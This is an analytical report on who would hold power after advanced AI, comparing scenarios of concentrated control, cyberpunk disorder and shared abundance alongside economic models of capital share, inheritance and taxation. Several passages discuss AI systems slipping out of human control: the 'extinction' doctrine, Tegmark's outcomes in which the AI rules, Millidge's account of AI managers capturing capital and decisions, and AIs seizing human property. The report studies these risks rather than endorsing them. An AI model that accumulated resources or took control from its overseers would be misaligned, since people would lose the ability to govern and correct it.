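# Who Would Hold Power in a Society Transformed by AI: Scenarios of Concentrated Control, Cyberpunk Disorder and Abundance

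## The competing scenarios and the questions that separate them

Artificial intelligence (AI) may change who holds power in a society as well as how much that society produces. Economists, political theorists, computer scientists and novelists disagree about what the result will be. Some expect a single firm or government to run systems that everyone else needs. Others expect states to decay while rival companies and gangs divide up their former functions. A more hopeful group expects machines to produce so much, so cheaply, that nearly everyone lives well. A person can fear more than one outcome. In *Who Owns the Machines?*, the software engineer Ian Duncan (2026) worries about both cheap AI-assisted attacks on fragile infrastructure and a few companies exploiting the fear of AI to shut everyone else out of the technology.

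All of these scenarios assume that people still control the AI systems, which many researchers doubt. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion by how far AI is expected to develop. Under the "dominance" doctrine, whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming power over everyone else. Under "extinction", humanity loses control of AI and dies out or stays powerless for good. Under "replacement", AI takes over some or most human work but leaves the basic economic and geopolitical order intact. Who owns AI and who polices it matter a great deal under dominance and replacement, but under extinction they matter mainly until humanity loses control.

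Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people earn a wage for. AI in late 2026 is part of the way there, and its progress has been uneven. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) said that capabilities in software engineering and AI research were advancing very rapidly. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) described in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to check, which has improved fast, and its performance on long, open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced.

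The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's parameters (the numbers it learns in training), so anyone with the hardware can run it. This limits the developer's power over who uses the model, because once thousands of people have copied the file, the company cannot recall it or cut off access by closing customers' accounts.

Economists also split national income into a labour share, which goes to workers, and a capital share, which goes to the owners of productive assets such as factories, data centres and software. Machines that do the work of clerks and drivers could lower the labour share, and how badly those workers then fare depends a lot on whether they own any of those assets. The New Statesman quotes Peter Frase, an editor at the socialist magazine Jacobin, making the same point, that who gains from automation depends on "who owns" the robots.

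### One person in three futures

Take a payroll clerk in her forties, Ana, with a rented flat and one child. Her employer has replaced her with software.

In a future of concentrated control, one company supplies nearly all the AI in Ana's country. Her income is a monthly payment from the government, which raises the money from the company and runs its offices on the company's systems. She uses one account to book her doctor, file school forms and open the front door of her building. The police are public, but the same systems direct them. Ana lives comfortably until she helps organise a protest against the terms of the account and the company suspends it. Nobody arrests her, but her payments stop, the clinic cannot open her records, her lease does not renew, and she has no other company to turn to.

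In the cyberpunk version, Ana pieces together an income from short jobs for a logistics firm and for a man who resells stolen computing time. She rents AI by the hour from that week's cheapest provider. The city still has a police force, but it responds only when someone pays. The shopkeepers on her street subscribe to a security company, and two streets away a gang offers the same service with older drones. If she angers the security company, its guards may break down her door. She can move to a rival's district, but she cannot appeal to an authority above both.

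In the abundance scenario, food, energy, medicine and lessons cost very little. Ana has a legal right to an income from a public fund that owns part of the machines. Her AI is an open-weight model that runs on a computer in the basement, and a dozen firms sell better ones. The police answer to courts. Ana goes to her protest, and if she breaks a window there, she gets a lawyer and a hearing, and keeps her income and her AI while she waits for the hearing.

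### What the terms mean

Ana eats well in two of these stories, which differ in what happens in the week after the protest. The definitions therefore have to distinguish comfort from power.

In the *concentrated control scenario*, a small group (a firm, a government or a few owners) decides who may use advanced AI and on what terms. Control here means the ability to decide, whether or not the group uses it. A company that has never closed an account still has control if it could close one and nobody could force the company to reopen it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats corporate and state concentration as distinct patterns with much the same result, less freedom of action for individuals, so the difference between them may matter less than one would expect.

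*Dependence* means needing a service that one cannot replace, supply oneself or leave without serious loss, while its provider does not need one in return. The needing is already familiar. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives the example of phone numbers and smartphones, which people have slowly come to require in order to take part in society. The one-sidedness is a stronger condition, and most economic relationships so far have not met it. Frase explains why in *Four Futures*, an essay that Jacobin published in 2011. Workers depend on capitalists for access to factories and shops, capitalists depend on workers to run them, and robots would remove only the capitalists' half of the need. (Some writers think one-sided dependence has already arrived, under the name of technofeudalism: the claim that owners of digital platforms now collect rent from dependent users much as lords did from peasants.)

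The *cyberpunk scenario*, named after a genre of science fiction, combines advanced technology with weak states, powerful rival firms and armed or criminal groups, and a poor or insecure majority. A state is weak in this sense when it has lost its monopoly of force, so other organisations routinely use violence and the state can neither license nor stop them.

In the *abundance scenario*, AI makes most goods cheap and most people share in the plenty, though not necessarily equally. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* responds to the argument that AI will do all the work, including founding companies, and give everyone equally good investment advice, so every fortune will grow at the same rate. The economy would then grow spectacularly while rich and poor kept their relative positions forever. People with modest savings might live in plenty in such a world,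 but people with no savings would need someone to give them a share.

### Three questions

The scenarios differ in who can cut a person off from AI, whether the state keeps its monopoly on force, and whether most people live in plenty.

| Scenario | Who can cut a person off from AI? | Does the state keep its monopoly of force? | Do most people live in plenty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated control | A small group, with no appeal beyond it | Usually, unless the group takes it over | Possibly |
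| Cyberpunk | Rival firms or gangs, each on its own ground | No | No |
| Abundance | Anyone or no one | Usually | Yes |

Each scenario addresses a different question. Concentrated control is about access, cyberpunk is mostly about force, and abundance is about plenty, so the scenarios can overlap. The most important overlap is plenty with total dependence, which means that predictions that AI will make everyone rich and predictions that it will make everyone powerless may both be right. Abundance, as defined, is compatible with a single company being able to cut off access, as in Ana's first story before the company does so.

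Control and disorder can also coexist if rival firms all rent their models from one supplier. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes this kind of upstream control, in which countless applications depend on a few powerful models. Cyberpunk and abundance are the least compatible pair, though people in a city could perhaps have plenty to eat and still live in fear.

More familiar kinds of society make a useful test. Picture an oil monarchy that treats its citizens generously. The ruling family owns the wells, collects no income tax, and pays for housing, hospitals and university. Political scientists would call this a rentier state, one that lives on income from a resource and not on taxing its people's work. The citizens live in plenty, the army obeys the palace, and a decree can end any household's comfort. They are dependent in the full sense, because the family does not need their labour. Yet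 this is not concentrated control as defined above, which concerns AI: a family that buys its AI abroad is itself somebody's customer. If the family also owns the only AI its subjects can use, the kingdom is a case of control and abundance together. (And if foreign labourers outnumber the citizens and live badly, then most people there do not live in plenty, so the verdict also turns on who gets counted.)

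Unlike the oil king's country, a company town does not meet the definition of dependence. One mining firm owns the houses and the shop and pays the constable. It can ruin a family by dismissing one man, and the family may be poorer than any subject of the oil king. But the firm also depends on the miners, because a strike stops the mine. If machines replaced the miners, the town would meet the definition, even if the firm's houses and constable stayed the same. In both cases the state keeps its monopoly of force in law, since a government could in principle send its own police.

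In a city policed by rival firms, the state has lost its monopoly of force, but the cyberpunk scenario also requires a majority who are poor or insecure. The city does not fit that scenario if most residents are safe and prosperous and can change protector as easily as they change phone company. The closest scenario in Frase's essay is bleaker, with the rich living in fortified enclaves behind drones and private military contractors, and disorder outside.

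### Earlier attempts to sort the futures

Frase's *Four Futures* starts by assuming that the economy no longer needs human labour. It then combines two distinctions, abundant or scarce resources and equality or hierarchy, to get four societies. Frase later gave each society a chapter in a short book of the same name (Frase, 2016).

Equality with abundance gives communism, which is the abundance scenario with nobody controlling access. Hierarchy with abundance gives "rentism". Frase imagines a machine that can make any object, but people may use it only under licence, paying a fee to whoever owns the pattern for the object they want. The pattern owners control access, the state stays strong because it has to enforce the licences, and abundance is technically possible but withheld. Frase recognises that this system is vulnerable because people without jobs cannot pay the fees. The owners might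 have to tax themselves to fund a guaranteed income, and each would prefer that the others paid. If they did fund one, rentism would become the comfortable version of concentrated control.

Equality with scarcity gives socialism, where everyone has an equal right to use up energy and materials and a democratic state plans consumption. It matches none of the three scenarios, because the state keeps its power, goods are scarce and no small group is in charge. Hierarchy with scarcity gives "exterminism", the world of the guarded enclaves. This is the closest to cyberpunk, and Frase fears it could end with the rich killing the poor.

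Frase's scheme has no place for the question of force. The elite in it acts more or less as one class, so it hardly matters whether a firm, a cartel or a ministry gives the orders, or whether they fight each other. The New Inquiry's *The End Is Always Near* objects more generally that two axes leave out endless futures that depend on something else. Frase would probably not object strongly, since his essay presents the four societies as ideal types on sliding scales, and Szetela's review of the book reports that he expects a combination of all four and is not interested in which is more likely.

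In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes twelve outcomes for a world that tries, or declines, to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises them for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with AI risk. The outcomes differ on the three questions roughly as follows.

| Tegmark's scenarios | Access to AI | Force | Plenty |
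|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian Utopia | No private owner, as property is gone | Open | Yes, with a guaranteed income |
| Libertarian Utopia | Many owners | Open, though property rights hold | Open |
| Enslaved God | The humans who confine the AI | Probably the same humans | Up to them |
| 1984 | A surveillance state that bans some research | The state | Open |
| Benevolent Dictator, Protector God, Zookeeper, Gatekeeper | The AI itself | The AI, or states by its leave | Varies |
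| Reversion | No advanced AI to withhold | Open | Unlikely |
| Conquerors, Descendants, Self-destruction | No people left to exclude | None | None |

In Enslaved God, the purest case of concentrated control in any of these lists, humans confine a superintelligent AI, draw unimaginable wealth from it, and use that wealth well or badly as they choose. Tegmark doesn't say who those humans are or whether anyone could remove them, though these are the most important questions for a reader interested in power. He focuses on the relation between humans and AI. None of his twelve scenarios is a cyberpunk world of weak states and competing human firms.

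*Five Worlds of AI*, an April 2023 blog post by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, first separates possible futures by how far the technology goes. In AI-Fizzle, it stalls, and none of this report's three scenarios arrives. In Singularia, benevolent AIs give people unlimited abundance, but people depend on them completely. In Paperclipalypse, AIs wipe out humanity.

The two middle worlds, Futurama and AI-Dystopia, share their technical assumptions. In Futurama, AI remains a tool, reduces poverty and does more good than harm. In AI-Dystopia, it extends surveillance by governments and companies, destroys jobs while enriching a tiny elite, and removes an old check on oppression, the ability of human subordinates to refuse orders. Aaronson and Barak recommend antitrust and open-science rules to keep Futurama from turning into AI-Dystopia, so for them the difference depends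 largely on who has access to AI. They do not ask whether the governments and companies doing the surveillance would be allies or enemies. They also assign no probabilities to the scenarios, and they allow that people could disagree about whether a given future was Futurama or AI-Dystopia.

Any short list of scenarios will leave some out. *60+ Possible Futures* includes an AI company's seizure of power and a fairly shared "human retirement", but also a world of humans, robots and digital minds in which no single agent can overpower all the rest. A more serious omission is people whom nobody bothers to control. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026), on the prospects of the Global South, points out that colonial empires at least needed the labour and resources of the places they ruled, and that an economy run on AGI might need neither. In its middle-ground future, informal economies carry on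 but lose touch with the AI systems that handle credit, insurance and logistics. A street trader in that position does not depend on an AI provider and has no access that anyone could cut off. Of the three questions, only the one about plenty applies to her, and the answer is no.

### The view that AI is an ordinary technology

Some analysts expect none of the three scenarios. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor named this position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They argue that AI affects the economy in separate steps: researchers invent methods, companies turn the methods into products, and people and organisations adopt the products and rearrange their work around them. Each step takes time and the last are slow, so they expect the large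 economic effects to take decades. They also expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and supervising AI to become a growing part of ordinary jobs. The likely harms, in their view, resemble those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies, such as inequality. If they are right, the answers to the three questions would stay roughly as they are now: several companies could each refuse a customer, states would keep their armies and police, and prosperity would spread unevenly.

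Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. By July 2026, Narayanan was qualifying the framework, saying it holds unless there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI.

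Critics dispute different steps in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that gradual impacts would not make AI continuous with past technologies, since something unprecedented can also arrive gradually. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute comes down to whether AI can eventually do everything a human can, and sees no reason why it could not. That seems too quick, because Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that AI may become very capable and still expect laws, habits and slow-moving organisations to hold it back. The research institute RAND and the Centre for Future Generations have their own sets of scenarios. The Centre's *Advanced AI possible futures* rejects business as usual, arguing that even existing AI can change work and culture.

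Part of the disagreement is about timing. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's, and say they do not know what comes after it. A slow arrival would give courts, voters and competitors longer to react, but it would not settle who ends up in control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose their influence through small steps alone, as machines replace them in one role after another. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) doubts that the change would be so smooth, and expects public fear, politics and conflict to push it in directions that no fixed list of end states can cover.

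## Economic models of ownership after machines replace labour

Ana, the payroll clerk, lives on her salary. Once software does her job, her income depends on what she owns or what someone gives her. Economists have a fairly standard way to work out how much of a country's income would go to owners if everyone were in her position. The result depends largely on the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers.

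### Why capital's share could approach 100%

A common formula turns capital, K, and labour, L, into output, Y:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of capital. The number ρ describes how well machines can replace people, and it determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is 2, firms use about 2% more machines per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines. The formula is called "constant elasticity of substitution" because σ stays the same however many machines there are.

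If each machine and each worker earns what the last one of its kind adds to output, then

capital share ÷ labour share = [a ÷ (1 − a)] × (K ÷ L)^ρ

When σ is above 1, ρ is positive. Machines can multiply much faster than people, so K ÷ L grows without limit and capital's share tends to 1. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and the same accumulation shrinks capital's share. Suppose capital starts with 40% of income and machines per worker increase a hundredfold. With σ = 2, capital's share rises to about 87%, and another hundredfold increase takes it to 98.5%. With σ = 0.5, the first increase alone would cut it to less than 1%. (Nothing so drastic has happened in real economies, partly because better technology has also made each worker more productive, which works like an increase in L.)

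Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. In the formula above, pay per worker keeps rising as machines accumulate, but more slowly than owners' income. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) treats AI separately from other capital and finds two thresholds. More AI lowers labour's share once the elasticity of substitution between workers and AI exceeds 1, but it lowers wages only above about 3. Between those values, more AI raises wages while reducing labour's share.

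The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, σ, is probably below 1 today. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found fairly consistently that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy. Philip Trammell, an economist, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host, give the example of hammers. A third hammer adds little to what a person with two hands can do. When the rich accumulate capital, they therefore lower its return and raise wages, so the concentration of wealth corrects itself. The economist Thomas Piketty assumed the opposite in 2013, arguing that fortunes concentrate from one generation to the next until a war or a spendthrift heir intervenes. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future, because robots that need no human hands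 stay useful however many of them there are.

Capital's share can also approach 1 in other ways. In the model of *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), it does so even when tasks complement one another, because machines keep taking over more of them. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, split production into physical machines, including computers and robots, and the instructions that direct them, and neither is much use without the other. In their model, once AI can supply the instructions for every essential task, instructions become plentiful and hardware becomes the scarce input, so in the long run income goes to the owners of hardware, such as data centres, rather than the owners of programs.

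### From a high capital share to permanent fortunes

A country where all income goes to capital could still be equal if everyone owned the same amount of it. Trammell and Patel's argument therefore depends on several more premises, starting with who owns what when machines replace labour. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all wealth became equally productive, the income figure would rise to about 0.75.

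Trammell and Patel expect worse, because the poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in housing, and a cheap house contributes nothing to making robots or chips. Company shares should do much better, but the richest 1% of households own 54% of the publicly traded shares held by households, and the bottom half own 1%. Trammell and Patel think the income Gini could settle at a level such as 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return from then on. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

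Their next premise is that the rich will keep saving more and earning higher returns than others. The saving gap is well documented, though its causes are disputed. The gap in returns comes partly from fixed costs, since a large fund can pay for better managers and for research that a small saver can't afford. It also comes from access to privately held firms, whose share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Ordinary savers mostly cannot buy into these firms while they are growing fastest.

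A difference in saving rates alone can greatly widen the wealth gap between owners. For example, two owners might both earn 10% a year, though one is a hundred times richer than the other. If the poorer one reinvests half the return and lives on the rest, while the richer one reinvests 90%, their wealth grows by 5% and 9% a year respectively.

| | Poorer owner | Richer owner | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
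| Wealth at the start | $1 million | $100 million | 1 to 100 |
| Spending in the first year | $50,000 | $1 million | 1 to 20 |
| Yearly growth of wealth | 5% | 9% | |
| Wealth after 50 years | $11.5 million | $7.4 billion | 1 to 650 |
| Spending in the following year | $570,000 | $74 million | 1 to 130 |

The richer owner sacrifices little, since they spend twenty times as much as the poorer one from the first year. The poorer owner also gets richer, so this kind of divergence is compatible with the abundance scenario. If the richer owner also earned 12% instead of 10%, the ratio after 50 years would be about 1 to 1,470. A third person who started with nothing and had no wage to save from would still have nothing.

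Wealth gaps between families persist today too, but an heir who squanders a fortune can get a job, and a child from a poor family can become a surgeon. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to close off both routes. They also expect rich families to protect their fortunes, for instance with trusts that AI agents administer according to fixed rules. The same reasoning applies to countries. Poor countries have grown quickly by combining underused workers with imported equipment. If labour is worth little, they lose that route and stay roughly as far behind as they were.

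The last two premises are that governments do not redistribute on a large scale and that property stays secure. In *Dos Capital*, a commentary on the essay, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds others that Trammell and Patel leave mostly unstated: humans remain the main owners of capital, and they keep making sensible investment decisions in a world of minds much better than theirs. Mowshowitz calls it "basic math" that the conclusion follows from all these premises, but he disputes the premises themselves.

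### Why work would stop being a way up

*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (L Rudolf L, 2024) reached a similar conclusion a year earlier, without any growth theory, by asking what money can buy. Talent is currently surprisingly hard to buy. Samuel Langley had far more funding than the Wright brothers, who ran a bicycle shop, but they flew first. Rich people often cannot tell who is talented, talented people are scarce, and the best of them tend to care about something other than salary.

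AI that can replace human workers removes these difficulties. Buyers may still struggle to judge which system is best, but once one has been shown to work well, anyone who can pay for the computers can run a copy. It can do dull work all day and has no artistic vision that might conflict with the buyer's. Money therefore buys results far more reliably than before, while people whose only asset is their own ability can no longer sell it.

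L Rudolf L goes through the careers by which outsiders have risen. Founding a company has become easier, since AI lets a small team do more, but later an investment fund could turn money directly into hundreds of start-ups that AIs run, with no founder to share the proceeds. Science goes early because machines can check the results. Writers and philosophers may last somewhat longer, though a flood of machine-made ideologies would make it hard for any human one to stand out. Politics probably survives best, since voters are likely to want a human in the job. (L Rudolf L also expects a lot of politics inside organisations: when AI staff supply the expertise, the person who wins the internal struggle gets more.)

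The result would be a society in which people's importance depends on what they or their relatives did before AGI, such as an uncle's job at OpenAI. At best it would resemble a richer and more static Norway, where everyone lives well on a resource that nobody's work produces. L Rudolf L worries less about the inequality than about the lack of social change and the related possibility that states would lose their reasons to look after people. The argument about states later grew into the theory of the intelligence curse.

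In L Rudolf L's account, people's ranking becomes fixed. In Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the gaps in wealth keep growing, and the ranking can also change, because a patient family overtakes a richer one that spends freely. Neither account leaves an opening for someone who begins without capital.

### Would people still pay for human work?

The most direct way to rebut the argument is to show that labour would keep a good part of income. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, made that case to Trammell in June 2026 in a discussion that Patel hosted. Imas thinks people will keep paying for goods and services that involve a human, which he calls the relational sector. He is thinking more of doctors than of ballerinas. AI could do a doctor's paperwork while patients still paid extra to hear a diagnosis from a person.

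Imas has some evidence from an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. They valued a unique print much more highly when a person had made it than when AI had. When they learned that there were 500 copies, the price of the human-made print fell a lot and the price of the AI print did not change. Imas reads this as a sign that buyers want a connection with a particular maker. If people soon have all the machine-made goods they want, spending could shift to human-made goods, and labour's share of income could even rise.

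Trammell answers by imagining an economist in Mongolia in 1400 who predicts that once horses, yurts and yogurt are plentiful, people will spend everything on singers. In fact, people invented thousands of other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Trammell expects machines to keep producing new goods, though he allows that it could go either way. Patel raises the further difficulty that machines do not buy human services, such as a barista's, so money that people spend on machine-made goods need not return as spending on human services.

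I find it hard to see how anyone could settle this now.

Imas himself says economists have almost no data on how much people would pay to keep a human in a given job. Past automation is also a limited guide to full automation, because every supply chain so far has still needed people. Trammell points out that even for American computers and electronics, capital earns only about half the income once the labour that went into the machines and parts is counted.

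Brian Albrecht's reply, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026), accepts that capital's share of income may rise a long way, but argues that it would reach 100% only if machines were perfect substitutes for people in every task or if capital accumulated forever. Endless accumulation requires each new machine to earn more than its owner's costs, no matter how many machines already exist. Those costs include depreciation, which is high when fast progress quickly makes equipment obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want a 3% annual return, each new machine must always return more than 33% a year. Otherwise accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share at 60% or 70%, and workers still have wages to save.

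That middle outcome is a real possibility, and Trammell and Patel pass over it quickly. But the depreciation argument is weaker than the 33% figure suggests. A chip becomes obsolete because the same money now buys a better one, so its owner's loss comes with a gain in what new investment can produce. Physical decay such as rust brings no such gain. Mowshowitz objects more bluntly that Albrecht asks how easily capital replaces labour in a world where it already has.

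### Scarce inputs, heirs and taxes

Even if wages dwindle, the gains might not go to today's owners. When machines make mental work abundant, value should move to whatever remains scarce, such as land, energy or chip factories. Trammell and Patel note that much of the profit from railways went to people who shipped goods on them, and little to the engineers. Replying to L Rudolf L on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander doubts that even the chip designer Nvidia is a safe long-term investment, since design is mental work that a superintelligence could do.

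This is a good objection to the idea that one can name the winners. It offers less comfort to people who own nothing, because a chip factory is also capital they don't own. It is also not clear that it helps countries with minerals or oil, because natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, and Trammell and Patel expect that share to stay low until robots and solar panels begin to fill the available land.

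Families also spend and divide their wealth. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models an economy in which some households persistently earn better returns than others, which concentrates wealth. Even without wealth taxes, the Gini coefficient levels off at about 0.63, with the richest 1% holding around 24% of wealth. It stops rising because people die and are replaced by newcomers with little wealth, and because wage earners keep buying shares. That level is lower than the American figure today, so it deserves little weight, but the mechanism is informative because Trammell and Patel remove both limits by assuming that heirs inherit whole fortunes and workers have no wages to invest.

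Alexander considers whether the rich might use artificial wombs and robot nannies to have very many children. This would spread each fortune thinly, but he doubts it would matter much, since some of the rich would choose not to do it. Dividing fortunes also narrows the gap only if rich families have more heirs than others. In the table above, the richer owner would need about six and a half times as many heirs as the poorer one just to bring the ratio per heir back to 1 to 100.

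He also considers small savers. Suppose investments grow a thousandfold in the first year of an AI boom and everyone receives a basic income of $50,000. Someone who invests half of it has $25 million a year later, while a neighbour who spends it all has no investment gains. The inequality people notice might then be between neighbours, or between generations, since people alive at the start would have centuries more compound growth than those born later.

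Alexander gives particular weight to taxation among his reasons for doubt. Voters who tolerate billionaires for the sake of growth may be less willing to accept billionaires who are unemployed and immortal, and he finds it "pretty likely" that governments would act. In the example of the two fortunes, an annual tax of about 3.7% on the larger one would be enough to hold the ratio at 1 to 100.

Taxes on capital can be hard to collect. Trammell and Patel, who want a global tax on capital, worry that owners will move their investment abroad. If two countries start with equal stocks of capital and it earns 5% a year, redirecting new investment to the country with lower taxes takes around a decade to give it twice as much capital as the other. If capital earns 100% a year, this happens within a year. Albrecht adds that savers can escape even a worldwide tax by saving less, which leaves workers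 with fewer machines and lower wages. The lower wages would be a serious problem during a long transition, but much less of one once machines have replaced labour, because hardly any wages would be left to lower.

### Would anyone respect the title deeds?

Trammell and Patel's assumption that property will stay secure has drawn the most scorn. *On owning galaxies* attributes the belief that AI shares will one day buy moons and galaxies to "a huge lack of imagination for the future". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, compares humans claiming property in such a world to someone waving a crayon note at the sea. Mowshowitz thinks AIs might well respect one another's property and still take what humans own, since groups with wealth but no power have often lost their wealth that way.

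If they are right, long-run differences in saving rates don't matter. But expropriation would not necessarily spread power around. Alexander imagines a kindly superintelligence that evens out fortunes by its own moral judgement, but he does not expect one, because an AI company will want its AI to obey the company and a government will want it to obey the government. Whoever wins that contest could cancel everyone's shares and would have more control than any shareholder. So the insecurity of property makes permanent private fortunes less likely and, if anything, makes the concentrated control scenario more likely.

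Scott Alexander thinks the worry about capture by oligarchs is overdone. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, published on Astral Codex Ten in January 2026, he describes that outcome as a "tiny shoreline" between an ocean of annihilation and a continent of plenty, and jokes that even there the unlucky would get a moon from some philanthropist. Even a gift that large would leave people who live on it dependent on the giver, so the joke addresses comfort but hardly addresses power.

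### Millidge's objection: owners without control

The arguments so far all place human owners in power but disagree about which ones. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), the AI researcher Beren Millidge says he thinks it is a mistake to expect human owners to stay in power. He supposes that people own all the capital when the transition begins, that AI develops fairly slowly, and that nobody starts a war. Humanity would then resemble a landed aristocracy living on rents from a far more productive population of AIs, and he expects it to lose its position much as such aristocracies did during industrialisation.

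He argues that new technology changes what counts as capital. Landowners held the main asset of a farming economy, but then factories grew faster than farms. Owning a little of everything would guard against such changes, but that is hard to do when most of the growth happens in firms that do not exist yet. Even now, nobody can buy a share of every start-up. Many new firms also need little outside money, so their founders keep most of the earnings.

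If humans controlled all the capital and AI agents had to rent it, the owners could keep all the gains only by charging each agent the most it was willing to pay. Feudal landlords came close to this, because they knew what a field would yield and tenants had nowhere else to go. But in a fast-changing economy, an agent would know much more than the owner about what a machine will earn, so agents would keep some of the surplus, which they could save and invest.

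Small losses then compound. If 1% of the human share of capital passes to AIs in each round of investment, half of that share is gone after 69 rounds, and Millidge thinks that in practice incumbents keep less than half of new value. Faster growth shortens the rounds. Humans could keep getting richer while their share of the total falls towards zero.

How fast the human share of wealth falls depends heavily on what AIs capture. If they capture 1% of humans' yearly returns rather than 1% of the capital itself, then with returns of 10% and everything reinvested, the human share takes about 760 years to halve. The decline to zero also assumes that no wealth returns to people. If AIs paid people rent for land or computers, the human share could level off well above zero. The arithmetic therefore shows that ownership can pass from humans to AIs without theft, but not that this would happen within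 a lifetime.

Millidge's last reason does not depend on any leak. Shareholders already have limited control over their companies, because managers know the business and give it their full attention, while a typical investor holds small stakes in many firms. AI managers would be faster, better informed and better at coordinating with each other. People might keep their shares and dividends long after they stopped making important decisions, and Millidge suspects that their loss of control would become irreversible before any problem was visible in the ownership figures.

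In Wossnig's simulation, a similar leak occurs without independent AIs when a country rents its AI from a foreign company. The licence fees leave the country, the foreign owner reinvests them, and in the standard run foreigners end up owning about 70% of the country's capital. Growiec and colleagues remark that whether the gains go to foreigners or to autonomous AI makes no difference to inequality among the country's own people.

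The best reply to Millidge came in the comments on the version of his essay he posted to the forum LessWrong, *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*. If developers learn to build AI that is both competitive and fully loyal to its owner, the gap between owners and managers closes, and humans are no longer disadvantaged by knowing less, because the AIs that know more work for them. It would be as if the aristocrats who held some share of the capital in 1800 had also had the same share of all industrialists and workers devoted to making them richer. Human owners would then probably keep most of the capital, and the question would again be which humans own it.

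Millidge would accept part of this. He proposes keeping AIs as tools and preventing the growth of AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves financially. He sees little commercial reason to build independent agents when obedient ones are just as useful. Another commenter disagrees, arguing that companies will pay more for an employee who can pursue a goal for years than for one who needs a new instruction every hour.

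## Economic arguments for shared abundance

People who own no machines could still live well if the machines produced enough and someone shared part of the output with them. Several people who build advanced AI expect roughly this. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) that AI would push the cost of labour, and so of most goods, towards zero. He proposed an annual tax on large companies and land, with the proceeds going to every adult citizen. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, talks of a "universal high income", reasoning that a rich enough economy could afford to pay everyone generously. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that "fast economic growth should create the tax base for shared prosperity".

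That sentence combines two claims, that AI will make the economy enormously larger and that most people will get a good part of the increase. Amodei worries that the increase might not be shared, and that the economy could get stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting". He suggests wage insurance, a basic income funded by taxes on companies or capital gains, and investment accounts for everyone. Fortune reported in March 2026 that Musk had said taking everything from every billionaire would barely reduce America's national debt. That may be true of today's fortunes, but the case for abundance relies on future fortunes being much larger.

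### A model of growth to 2030

Amodei's own company has published one of the more detailed attempts to quantify the growth claim. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from the Anthropic Institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model the American economy up to 2030. They divide all work into tasks, such as reviewing a contract, and specify how many tasks AI affects, how often firms use it, and how much it saves each time.

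In their middle scenario, AI affects 30% of tasks (weighted by pay), firms use it in 40% of those cases, and each use cuts the cost by about 36%. AI is then used in 12% of the economy's work, and productivity rises by only about 3%. GDP rises by more than that because firms also invest in more machines.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
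| Yearly growth | Under half a point above normal | About twice normal | 15% |
| Labour share (60% today) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | Up a tenth of a point | Within the historical range | Nearly one in five knowledge workers |
| Workers' part of the extra output | About a fifth | About a tenth | None |

The last row follows from the GDP and labour-share figures. Growth is highest in the extreme scenario, but that is also where the market shares the gains least. The economy produces almost $11 trillion more than it would without AI, while workers as a group earn about what they would have earned anyway.

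Workers also fare very differently. In the extreme scenario, pay for knowledge work, such as Ana's job as a payroll clerk, ends up 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, while pay for other work, such as an electrician's, ends up 34% higher.

Owners gain so much partly because automating a task moves its whole wage bill to the owner of the software, even if the saving is small. They also gain because machines are scarce at first. In the substantial scenario, the average wage rises by 1.9%, but it would rise by 5.5% if firms could build all the equipment they wanted without driving up its cost. Firms can do this given enough time, and in standard models the return on capital then falls back to normal and the productivity gain goes to wages.

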